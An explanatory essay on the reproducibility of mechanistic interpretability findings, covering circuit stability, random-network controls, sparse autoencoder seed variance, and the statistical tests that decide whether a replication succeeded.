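*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits vary when the model stays the same. The models were GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, identifying the indirect object in a short story (IOI), and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt (Greater-Than).

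They found circuits with EAP-IG and changed the data in three ways. They bootstrapped 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others drop out. They also generated new prompts, and they reworded the existing ones except for the agreement prompts. The last two columns below therefore average only the five combinations of model and task that all three conditions include.

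| Change to the data | Jaccard index | Circuit error | Jaccard index, same five | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New prompts | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Rewording | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Oddly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. The original dataset seems to have produced poor circuits from the start. On IOI, the circuits for the base Llama model had an error of 0.65 before any resampling and 0.66 after it, compared with 0.15 for new prompts. This counts against Méloux and colleagues' interpretation of the high error under bootstrapping as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. The low overlap is better evidence of instability than the high error.

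One cause of the low overlap is that an edge's actual importance differs between prompts. When the researchers measured effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Choosing a circuit then involves applying a cut-off to these noisy averages, so a small shift can change whether an edge is included.

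The researchers also kept the data fixed and tried seven analysis settings on the instruction-tuned Llama. On Greater-Than, six of the seven circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20. Those six included the most central of the seven circuits, and its Jaccard index with the other five ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. The lowest value came from a circuit with 10 edges, only 3 of which were among the central circuit's 28. The difference in size explains part of this, because the index would have been only 0.36 even if all 10 edges had been among the 28.

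So a circuit's score can stay steady while its components change, but a steady score can still be poor. On subject-verb agreement, all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of prompts. A second team should also score an empty circuit, because if it does about as well, a steady score means very little.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index under bootstrapping exceeds 0.8. Across their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 Small's agreement circuit exceeded this threshold, and it consisted of a single edge.

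These figures cover only EAP and its variants. In the larger models that Makou and colleagues studied, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure for image models that gave nearly the same circuit with every seed (average overlap 0.973). Stability also depends on the unit of analysis. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) repeated an analysis of the protein model ESM-3 with five seeds. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit, 149 appeared in at least four, but only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons did.

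### When different circuits do the same job

Two circuits with no components in common can both be correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) gives a minimal example. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the model perfectly, and so does one containing only B. If two teams each published a different one of these circuits, each result would seem to refute the other.

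The two one-component circuits are the same size, so a preference for small circuits can't decide between them. A different intervention can show that both are incomplete. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The circuit with only A makes the same error when the researcher sets B to 1 instead. Only the circuit with both components passes both tests. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

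Makou and colleagues found similar redundancy in real models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". Makou and colleagues varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

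To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished those circuits. For the copying task, the tests could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so they could have missed smaller specialisations.

In other cases, different circuits do reflect different computations. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. Two teams that phrase the same task differently may therefore find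 different circuits and both be right.

This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after rewording. But they averaged over whole datasets, which may hide differences between templates, and their rewordings may have been milder. A second team that finds a circuit with different edges can test whether the mechanism also differs by running each circuit on the other team's prompts. If both circuits work equally well on both sets, the difference in edges is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

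### The seed of the analysis and the seed of the model

In all these experiments, the researchers reran the analysis on a fixed network. The analysis seed controls choices such as which prompts they sample. The model seed controls the network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. An SAE's training seed counts as an analysis seed, because the language model stays the same when researchers train another SAE on it.

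A circuit that is stable across analysis seeds may still be specific to one network. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Jaccard indices of 0.8–1.0 between circuits from three analysis seeds. This is good evidence that the method is reliable, but it can't show whether the same circuit would form in a retrained model.

It is also less obvious what "the same circuit" means in a second network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a finding could recur:

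- Function: some component does the same job, wherever it is.
- Position: the component is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Development: it forms at a similar point in training.
- Relations: it works with the same kinds of components.
- Configuration: it corresponds to a similar region or structure in the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers two circuits the same only if they at least perform the same function. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, like a feature's number in an SAE, so there is no reason to expect "head 3 in layer 4" to play the same role after retraining.

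Trott examined the position and development of heads that attend to the previous token. The experiment covered nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. Each head's score is the share of a token's attention that goes to the token just before it, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The development curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for different sizes. The similar timing is more convincing than these correlations, because any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly.

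The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. So a claim that Pythia develops previous-token heads early in training would replicate, but a claim about their exact location might not. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment doesn't show that they affect the models' predictions in the same way.

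### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A finding can recur with every seed and still reveal nothing about what a model learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately didn't correct for the large number of tests, so a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

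*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its test is to run a complete analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, usually one with random weights, and see whether the analysis still produces an explanation. Researchers have used probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and several other methods to produce plausible explanations of random networks.

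Correcting for multiple tests removes the easiest cases. In the harder ones, the result is far above chance but no better than a random network would give. The paper therefore recommends repeating the analysis on $B$ random networks and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks can give a $p$ below 0.05, but only if none of them matches or beats the trained one.

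The researchers applied this test to BERT, an older language model from Google, using 100 random copies. Classifiers trained on BERT's activations were far better than guessing at detecting whether film reviews were positive, but they weren't significantly better than classifiers trained on the random copies at any layer. When the task was identifying parts of speech, BERT's classifiers were significantly better only at the middle layers.

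In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a retitled version of the SAE study mentioned earlier, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in some cases keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). They also fed the trained model pure noise, using a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

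The noise gave interpretability scores near chance. The randomised models scored much closer to the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. So the score responds to structure in the activations, but that structure doesn't have to come from training.

A common reply is that a random network isn't empty, because it still carries structure from its inputs. Suppose each input $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary $D$, with strengths $z$ that are mostly zero. A layer of random weights $W$ then gives

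$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the strengths stay the same, so an SAE can still recover a sparse description. This holds exactly only for a linear layer. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with nonlinear layers could preserve the sparse structure and perhaps strengthen it.

On this view, an SAE that finds a feature for the word "contract" in a random network has correctly detected a word in the input, but it would be a mistake to treat the feature as something the model learned. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models, features activated on a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models they still activated on only one or a few. They conclude that average interpretability scores can miss this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

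A replication needs this kind of control because two teams can agree for reasons unrelated to the original claim. Suppose the original team reports an interpretability score of 0.80, the second team gets 0.79, and a randomised model scores 0.78. The second team would have got much the same score whatever the model had learned, so the agreement is almost no evidence for the original claim.

The control has to suit the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that in Pythia-160M, a linear model could predict about 45% of the variance in places' coordinates from the embeddings alone. The figure fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Randomising the embeddings as well would have made it impossible to separate what the layers add from what the embeddings already contain.

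For circuits, researchers can also compare against random edges in the trained model. *Where Animacy Lives* reports that removing the 20 most important edges cut GPT-2's accuracy to 2%, while removing any of 100 other sets of 20 edges, drawn from lower in the ranking, left it at 93% or higher. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applies a similar control to stability. Its circuits varied across reasonable analysis choices, with an instability score of 0.27, but random circuits of the same size scored 0.42, so unstable circuits can still contain real information.

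### What carries over from dictionaries to circuits

As with SAEs, similar scores are weak evidence that two analyses found the same circuit. A difference between their results is hard to interpret without rerunning the original method to see how much its own results vary.

A Jaccard index can't be compared directly with the share of matched features, because the index is stricter. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share 72% of their edges, while two dictionaries that share 42% of their features would have an index of only 0.27.

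Researchers can compare two circuits from the same model by counting the edges they share. They don't have to match components first, as they would with directions, because an attention head is the same component in every analysis. This advantage disappears when the circuits come from separately trained models.

SAEs and circuits are also unstable for different reasons. Two SAEs often disagree about rare features because missing one adds little to the loss. Two circuits can disagree because the model has several routes to the same answer, or because many edges score near the cut-off. More training may make SAEs agree better, but it isn't an option for a circuit found in a finished model. More prompts or a better scoring method may help with edges near the cut-off, but neither will remove a redundant route.

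Some circuits use SAE features as their components, so they can inherit both kinds of instability. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds such circuits in Gemma 2 2B and combines their features into vectors for steering the model. Across resamples of the example texts, the circuits' edges had a Jaccard index of 0.58–0.77, but the steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.90–0.97 and changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts.

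That experiment varied only the example texts. A new dictionary could change the circuit much more. In the GPT-2 seed experiments, features had an average 75% chance of reappearing. If each feature in a ten-feature circuit had that chance, independently of the others, the complete circuit would reappear only about 6% of the time. The steering effect might still replicate, since a different set of features can add up to nearly the same vector.

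## Which statistical test should decide?

Reconstruction scores, features and circuits all vary when researchers repeat the same procedure, so a second team needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be chance. Other sciences have tried many. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) found 50 measures in the replication literature, each suited to a different question, and concluded that no single one is best.

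### One project, four success rates

The best-known example comes from psychology. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, reported the results of repeating 100 published studies. The share that succeeded depended heavily on the definition of success:

| Criterion | Studies covered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Significant effect in the original direction | 97 | 36% |
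| Original effect inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 95 | 47% |
| Replication team's own judgement | 100 | 39% |
| Significant effect after pooling original and replication | 75 | 68% |

Even if every original effect had been real and accurately estimated, some replications would have failed. About 89 of the 97 would have reached significance, but only 35 did. On the confidence interval test, the expected success rate was 78.5% among the 73 studies where the researchers could calculate it, and the actual rate in those studies was 41%.

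On average, the effects in the replications were half as large as the originals. When an effect shrinks by half, the pooled result can still be significant even if the replication alone is not and its confidence interval excludes the original effect. The pooled rate is also valid only if the original results were unbiased. Journals prefer positive results, so many of the original effects were probably overstated, and pooling carries that bias into the combined estimate.

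### How the criteria can disagree about one result

The same disagreement can arise over a single interpretability result. Suppose a paper reports that a new SAE recipe beats an older one by 0.05 in probing accuracy, based on three training runs of each. A second team trains ten of each and finds an advantage of 0.02. Suppose accuracy has a known standard deviation of 0.025 between runs of either recipe. With $n$ runs of each recipe, the standard error of the advantage is $0.025\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.020 for the original and 0.011 for the replication.

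| Criterion | What it tests | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | Whether the new effect differs from zero in the original direction | 0.02 is 1.8 standard errors above zero | Failure |
| Confidence interval | Whether the replication's 95% interval contains the original effect | −0.002 to 0.042 excludes 0.05 | Failure |
| Prediction interval | Whether the new effect is within the range expected from the original | 0.004 to 0.096 includes 0.02 | Success |
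| Small telescopes | Whether the new effect is smaller than the original study could reasonably have detected | Upper bound of 0.038 is above the cut-off of 0.031 | No failure shown |
| Equivalence | Whether the two effects differ by less than a chosen margin, here 0.02 | −0.008 to 0.068 extends beyond the margin | Inconclusive |
| Replication Bayes factor | Whether the new data fit the original effect better than no effect | About 1.04 | Uninformative |

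The confidence interval treats the original 0.05 as exact, although it came from only three runs of each recipe. The prediction interval, which Patil, Peng and Leek proposed for replications, allows for error in both studies:

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.020^2 + 0.011^2} \approx 0.05 \pm 0.046$$

This is fairer to the original result, but it makes an imprecise result hard to contradict. A replication that found an advantage of 0.005, a tenth of the published one, would still count as consistent with it.

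Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" test addresses that problem by considering what the original study could detect. A replication counts as a failure if its effect is significantly smaller than the effect the original design had a 33% chance of detecting. That threshold is about 1.52 of the original study's standard errors, or 0.031. Here, the replication's one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.011, or 0.038, which is above the threshold, so the test doesn't show a failure. If the second team had found an advantage of 0.01, the bound would have been 0.028 and the replication would have counted as a failure. Even then, a small advantage could exist, but the original study would have been too weak to give good evidence of it.

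The replication Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the new result. One is that the advantage is zero. The other is that it is somewhere around 0.05, with the uncertainty that the original study left:

$$\text{BF} = \frac{\mathcal{N}(0.02;\ 0.05,\ 0.023^2)}{\mathcal{N}(0.02;\ 0,\ 0.011^2)} \approx 1.04$$

Each term is the height of a normal curve at 0.02. A ratio near 1 means the new data barely favour either hypothesis. With a new advantage of 0.01, the ratio would be 0.16, or about 6 to 1 in favour of no advantage. Heyard and colleagues list other Bayes factors, including one that tests whether the two effects are equal.

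Pooling the two studies gives a significant advantage of 0.027, with a standard error of 0.010. So a team could honestly report this result as a success or a failure depending on the criterion, which is a good reason to choose the criterion before training anything. For a claim that the new recipe is better, readers would learn more from the size of the advantage and its interval than from any of these verdicts.

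Significance is also meaningless for some claims. We can test whether an advantage or the effect of switching off a feature differs from zero, but nobody doubts that an SAE's unexplained variance is above zero. For claims about a score like this, the prediction interval and the equivalence test are more useful.

### What counts as one repetition

Psychologists usually count people to get their sample size. An interpretability team might count tokens instead, which would make its sample enormous and its results look much more precise than they are.

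Suppose a team scores two SAEs on a million tokens each, and the error on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the tokens were independent, each average would have a standard error of 0.0001. But suppose the average error also varies between runs of the same recipe, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Two of those runs would typically differ by about 0.006, which is 40 times the standard error of the difference calculated from tokens. Almost any two runs of the same recipe would then look significantly different.

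The token-based test tests only whether these two particular SAEs perform differently on this kind of text, which is enough for someone choosing which one to download. Testing a claim about a recipe takes several training runs, because the recipe could have produced many different SAEs.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for interpretability research. In one experiment, the system fine-tuned models on data from a model with an unwanted trait and measured how often the new models showed that trait. The researchers correctly treated the training run as the unit, plotting each run as a separate point and calculating confidence intervals from three runs. With so few runs, a 95% interval for the average extends 2.5 standard deviations either way, compared with 1.1 if the true standard deviation were known. The wider interval is correct because three runs give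 only a rough estimate of how much runs vary.

Many original SAE results come from a single run, so the second team has to estimate how much results vary between runs from the seed baseline described earlier.

### Separating the sources of variation

A benchmark score can change because of the training seed, the point at which the researcher stops training, or the evaluation seed. A simple model adds these up:

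$$y = \mu + a + b + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the recipe's long-run average, $a$ is the effect of the training seed, $b$ that of the checkpoint (the saved state of the SAE at one point in training), and $e$ that of the evaluation seed. If the team trains $T$ SAEs, stops them all at the same point, and scores each one $E$ times, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{TE}$$

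More evaluations of the same SAE reduce only the last term. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.025 between training runs and 0.003 between evaluations, as in the earlier figures for sparse probing. Scoring one SAE five times leaves the standard deviation of the mean score at 0.025, while scoring five SAEs once each reduces it to 0.011.

In the four-variant Matryoshka experiment described earlier, Chanin split the variation in a similar way, using nine checkpoints from each run. These are some of the resulting shares:

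| Metric | Between variants | Between training seeds | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of live features | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| TPP, 100 features | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Squared error depends on when training stops and hardly at all on the seed. Part of the variation between checkpoints is real improvement from further training, so the team should compare SAEs after the same number of training tokens. For sparse probing with one feature, the team needs more training runs. For TPP, averaging several late checkpoints would remove some of the noise but wouldn't fix the test's other faults.

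Nine checkpoints from one run can't substitute for nine training runs, because they all share one seed. A team that publishes only its best checkpoint also biases its result upward. If the fluctuations between checkpoints were independent, the best of nine would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A second team that used the same recipe but reported its final checkpoint would then appear to do worse.

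The share between variants would be above zero even if the variants were identical, because averages of noisy runs always differ a little. Chanin simulated 5,000 experiments of pure noise, and the share exceeded 5% in about a fifth of them, 10% in about 2%, and 20% in fewer than one in a thousand. The 5% share for sparse probing is therefore no evidence that the variants differ. The split also has no separate term for noise from evaluation seeds, so a team has to measure that noise by rescoring a fixed SAE.

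### A prediction interval for the doubled loss

In the hypothetical replication, suppose that the original team's single run left 10% of the variance unexplained. The second team trains its own recipe with five seeds and gets an average of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.004. A 95% prediction interval for one more run is

$$\bar{y} \pm t_{n-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

The 1 under the square root stands for the variation of the new run, and the $1/n$ for the uncertainty in the average of the existing ones. The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ allows for having estimated the standard deviation from only $n$ runs. With five runs it is 2.78, so the interval is

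$$0.20 \pm 2.78 \times 0.004 \times \sqrt{1.2} = 0.20 \pm 0.012$$

or 0.188 to 0.212. The original 0.10 is far outside, so a change of seed is not a plausible explanation. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, derived the more usual version for psychology, which starts from the original result and both sample sizes to predict the replication. A single SAE run can't support that calculation, so here the second team's runs provide the interval and the original is the result to check against it.

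Using the confidence interval for the average instead is a common mistake. That interval omits the 1 under the square root and runs from 0.195 to 0.205. Another run of the same recipe would fall outside an interval like this about a third of the time.

The number of runs matters most when there are very few:

| Training runs | Half-width in standard deviations | Interval for mean 0.20 and s = 0.004 |
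|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 0.138–0.262 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.180–0.220 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.188–0.212 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.191–0.209 |

Two runs would have been enough to rule out the seed as the cause of a doubling, if they gave the same standard deviation. The team would need far more runs to investigate an original result of 0.19.

The calculation assumes that results are normally distributed across runs, which is wrong if training occasionally breaks down. If 5% of runs failed outright, a team would see no failures in five runs 77% of the time, and its interval would not reflect the risk of failure. The interval also assumes that the original recipe's results vary about as much as the second team's. This assumption hardly matters for a gap this large, because the original results would have to be many times as variable to make 0.10 unsurprising.

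### How far apart must two scores be?

Often each team has just one score. Chanin calculated how large the gap between two such scores has to be to exceed evaluation noise. If the scores have independent errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ is known, a difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$.

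But $\sigma$ isn't known. The audit estimated it by scoring one SAE five times, which gives an estimate $s$ with 4 degrees of freedom. Five scores don't determine a standard deviation very well, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from $0.6s$ to $2.9s$. Replacing 1.96 with the matching $t$ value of 2.776 allows for that uncertainty:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

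With $s = 0.003$, this gives the 0.012 quoted earlier for sparse probing at k = 5.

Averaging over $S$ seeds for each SAE shrinks the threshold. Chanin gives the formula

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

and says that the threshold falls to about $1.6s$ for three seeds and $1.0s$ for five. The formula actually gives $2.3s$ and $1.5s$:

$$S = 3:\quad 2.776 \times \sqrt{2/3} = 2.27$$

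$$S = 5:\quad 2.306 \times \sqrt{2/5} = 1.46$$

Both printed figures are what the formula would give without the 2 under the square root, which is needed because both averages contain error. This mistake can change a verdict. For SCR with 500 features, where $s$ was 0.022, the formula gives a threshold of 0.050 with three seeds, while the printed figure gives 0.035. A gap of 0.04 would therefore be significant by the printed figure but not by the formula.

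The formula's $2S-2$ degrees of freedom also assume that the team estimates $s$ from its own two sets of scores. If it instead takes $s$ from the audit's five rescorings, it has only 4 degrees of freedom, and the threshold for five seeds is $1.8s$. The noise can be up to twice as large on one SAE as on another, so Chanin recommends measuring it on the SAE in question when precision matters.

A gap smaller than the threshold doesn't show that the SAEs are equal. If the true difference were equal to the threshold, the measured gap would still fall below it about half the time.

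### Showing that two results are the same

To claim that a result replicated, the team needs positive evidence that the difference is small. An equivalence test provides this by checking whether the difference could plausibly be as large as a chosen margin in either direction. It uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

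Suppose that the original SAE scores 0.852 on sparse probing and the second scores 0.845, with $s = 0.003$ from five rescorings. The difference is 0.007, and its 90% interval is

$$0.007 \pm 2.132 \times 0.003 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.007 \pm 0.009$$

or −0.002 to 0.016. With a margin of 0.02, the SAEs are equivalent. With a margin of 0.01, the result is inconclusive, because the interval extends past 0.01 but also includes zero.

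This test accounts only for evaluation noise, so it supports the claim that these two SAEs perform about equally well on the benchmark, but not that the two recipes do. If the standard deviation between training runs were 0.025, estimated from three runs, the interval would widen to about ±0.10, which is far too wide to establish equivalence with either margin.

More training runs would help, but the number needed can be large. With a standard deviation of 0.025 and a margin of 0.02, the teams would need about 27 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the recipes are equal. If the original team trained only one SAE and can't train more, the second team can't compensate by training more of its own, because the uncertainty from the original run alone would make the interval at least ±0.041, about twice the margin.

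A test for a difference and a test for equivalence can be combined. The correspondence test, which Heyard and colleagues describe, has four outcomes:

| | Equivalence shown | Equivalence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant difference** | Trivial difference | Difference |
| **No significant difference** | Equivalence | Inconclusive |

Trivial differences are common with precise measures like reconstruction loss. For example, the small penalty that Delisle and Tan added to their GPT-2 recipe changed the loss by only half a percent. If both losses were averages of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.0003, the difference would still be statistically significant, and the test would correctly classify it as trivial. That classification would apply only to the loss, because the same penalty made important features far more reproducible.

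"Inconclusive" should be a normal verdict. It means that the data are compatible both with no difference and with one large enough to matter. Because of its noise, such a replication counts as a failure under the significance criterion if the original reported an effect, but as a success if the team only checks for a significant difference between the studies. It is more useful to publish the interval and say which source of variation makes it so wide, so that the next team knows whether it needs more training runs or just more evaluations.

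### Choosing the margin

The example above changes from equivalent to inconclusive when the margin falls from 0.02 to 0.01, so a team that chose the margin after seeing the scores could choose its conclusion. Teams should publish the margin before they see the scores, and base it on the largest difference that wouldn't change the original conclusion.

For a ranking, we can calculate the margin from the gap between scores. Suppose the original paper's best recipe beat the next by 0.03. If the two scores could each shift by up to $m$ in opposite directions, the ranking is certain to hold only if $2m$ is less than 0.03, so the margin for each score should be below 0.015.

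For reconstruction loss, the team could base the margin on a change in the recipe that it already understands. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, halving the dictionary size raised the unexplained variance by 18%. A margin of 18% is defensible if the original conclusion would still be convincing with a dictionary half the size, but it would be far too generous if the conclusion depends on the SAE beating its competitors by 5%.

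For an effect on the model, the margin could be a fraction of the original effect. For example, a team might decide that switching off the legal feature must reduce the model's performance on contracts by at least half as much as it did originally. Choosing that fraction is a judgement about what would still count as the same finding, and no statistical test can settle it.

The margin should reflect how large a difference matters, not the measurement noise, which determines what a team can detect. If the margin grew with the noise, the least reliable benchmarks would have the widest margins, and success would be easiest to declare on them. When the noise is too large for a sensible margin, the team needs more data or a better benchmark.

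### Many metrics and missing features

SAE papers often report many scores, and each extra score is another chance for a false alarm. If a team compared identical recipes on the 34 metrics in Chanin's audit, testing each at the 5% level, it should expect one or two significant differences. The chance of at least one would be 83% if the metrics were independent. Many measure overlapping things, so they aren't independent, but the risk is still substantial.

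The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With a noise estimate based on only five rescorings, this raises the minimum reliable difference from $3.93s$ to about $11s$, which would miss many real differences. It is usually better to choose one main metric for each claim in advance. The remaining scores can then help explain the result without deciding it.

Requiring every metric to show equivalence doesn't increase the risk of a false success, so no correction for multiple tests is needed, but even a faithful replication will often fail. If five independent tests each had an 80% chance of confirming equivalence, all five would do so only 33% of the time.

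Striking patterns across metrics also need to be compared with chance. In Chanin's experiment with similar Matryoshka variants, nine of the 34 metrics had a different winner with each of the three training seeds. If winners were chosen at random, we would expect this for 37.5% of the metrics, or about 13 of the 34. The count illustrates how unstable the rankings are, but it isn't separate evidence that the metrics are bad.

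A run usually either produces a particular feature or doesn't, so the team should compare counts. Suppose that the legal feature appears in all ten reruns of the original recipe but is missing from the second team's only run. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the successes this unevenly, gives a probability of 1 in 11, so a single failed run can't reach the 5% level here. If the second team did five runs and the feature were missing from all five, the probability would fall to 1 in 3,003. But if the feature appeared in only four of the ten original reruns, the probability for those five failed runs would be 15%, which is weak evidence of a difference.

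### Can an automated evaluator decide?

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) introduce MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reruns interpretability experiments and judges the results. They tried it on 30 research projects, ten by human researchers and twenty by an AI agent. One agent repeats the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the original report, and another compares the results. One item on the system's checklist requires the new numbers to match the originals within 5%.

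In one project, an AI agent looked for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete acronyms such as "CEO". Its report cited a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for the circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The gap was more than 8% and appeared in all three evaluation runs, so the system flagged it, although the human reviewer had found no problem. The results differed because the original code used only the first 20 examples, without disclosure, while MechEvalAgent followed the instructions and used the full dataset.

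The flag was useful because it exposed an undisclosed choice. As a verdict on whether the result replicated, however, it needed an estimate of how much the correlation varies between samples of 20 examples. If each example contributed one pair of values, a standard approximation (Fisher's transformation) gives a 95% confidence interval for the original correlation:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.66) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{20 - 3}}\right) \approx 0.31 \text{ to } 0.85$$

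The new value of 0.72 is well inside the interval around the original estimate. If the correlation over the full dataset is 0.72, about three in four random samples of 20 would give a value more than 5% away from it. The original number was imprecise, but there is no sign that it was wrong.

The three evaluation runs all used the full dataset, so their agreement shows that the 0.72 is repeatable, but not how much the result might differ on a sample of 20. Two further checks would settle the matter with little effort. Running the code on the original 20 examples should give 0.66 again, and drawing many random sets of 20 would show how much the correlation varies.

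A fixed tolerance of 5% can also be too loose for some scores and too strict for others. It is over 20 times the seed-to-seed standard deviation of the loss in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 runs, so a real change in the recipe could pass. On SCR with 500 features, rescoring the same SAE would break the 5% limit more than half the time. The verdict can also depend on how the team expresses the result. A fall in explained variance from 0.90 to 0.86 passes as a 4.4% drop, but the same change fails when expressed as a 40% rise in unexplained variance.

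The rule for combining runs also affects how often sound results fail. MechEvalAgent passes an item only if all three runs pass it. If each run had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 27% of sound results would fail under this rule, compared with about 3% under majority vote. Bai and colleagues found that majority voting raised agreement with human reviewers from somewhat above 80% to 89.4%. That agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy, because each project had one reviewer and all three reviewers had co-written the paper.

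Wang and colleagues tested how well their system reproduced 16 papers. They had human experts and a language model judge the outcomes instead of setting a fixed tolerance. This resembles the subjective criterion from the psychology project. Even if two judges agree on whether a number looks close enough, they still need to know how much it varies between runs.

Researchers often don't report uncertainty. In Bai and colleagues' evaluation, 80% of the projects failed the checklist item for it, including all twenty by the AI agent. An automated evaluator therefore usually can't look up the variance, but can estimate it by repeating the experiment with new seeds and samples.

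## What does a failed replication say about the original claim?

A test can show that two results really differ without showing which claim the difference counts against. The hypothetical SAE paper made four kinds of claim: that a recipe gives certain scores, that a feature exists, that the feature has a certain effect on the model, and that the method is useful. In real replications, one of these has often failed while another held up. In at least one case, the replication succeeded even though the original interpretation was mostly wrong.

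### Nanda's rare features

In 2023, Anthropic published a paper that used an SAE to split the feedforward layer of a one-layer language model into interpretable features. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Neel Nanda, 2023) repeated the study on a different one-layer model, using an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on 2 billion tokens.

Much of the original result replicated. The SAE's reconstruction avoided 92% of the damage that zeroing the layer does to the model's predictions, compared with 25% for replacing the layer with its average activation. Six of the first eight ordinary features that Nanda inspected seemed interpretable, including one for text in titles and headlines. With a sample of only eight, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 35% and 97%.

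About 60% of Nanda's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, while in the original 7% were ultra-rare and another 4% were dead. Nanda's rare features didn't seem interpretable, and leaving them out lowered the 92% score only to 91%. If three quarters of the other features were interpretable, about 30% of the whole dictionary would be. Counting the rare features could therefore change whether a claim about the share of interpretable features replicates.

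The rare features also had nearly the same encoder direction, with 97.5% of them having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of the rare features were active. But their decoder directions varied widely. When Nanda trained another SAE with a new seed, nearly the same encoder direction appeared again, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two averages.

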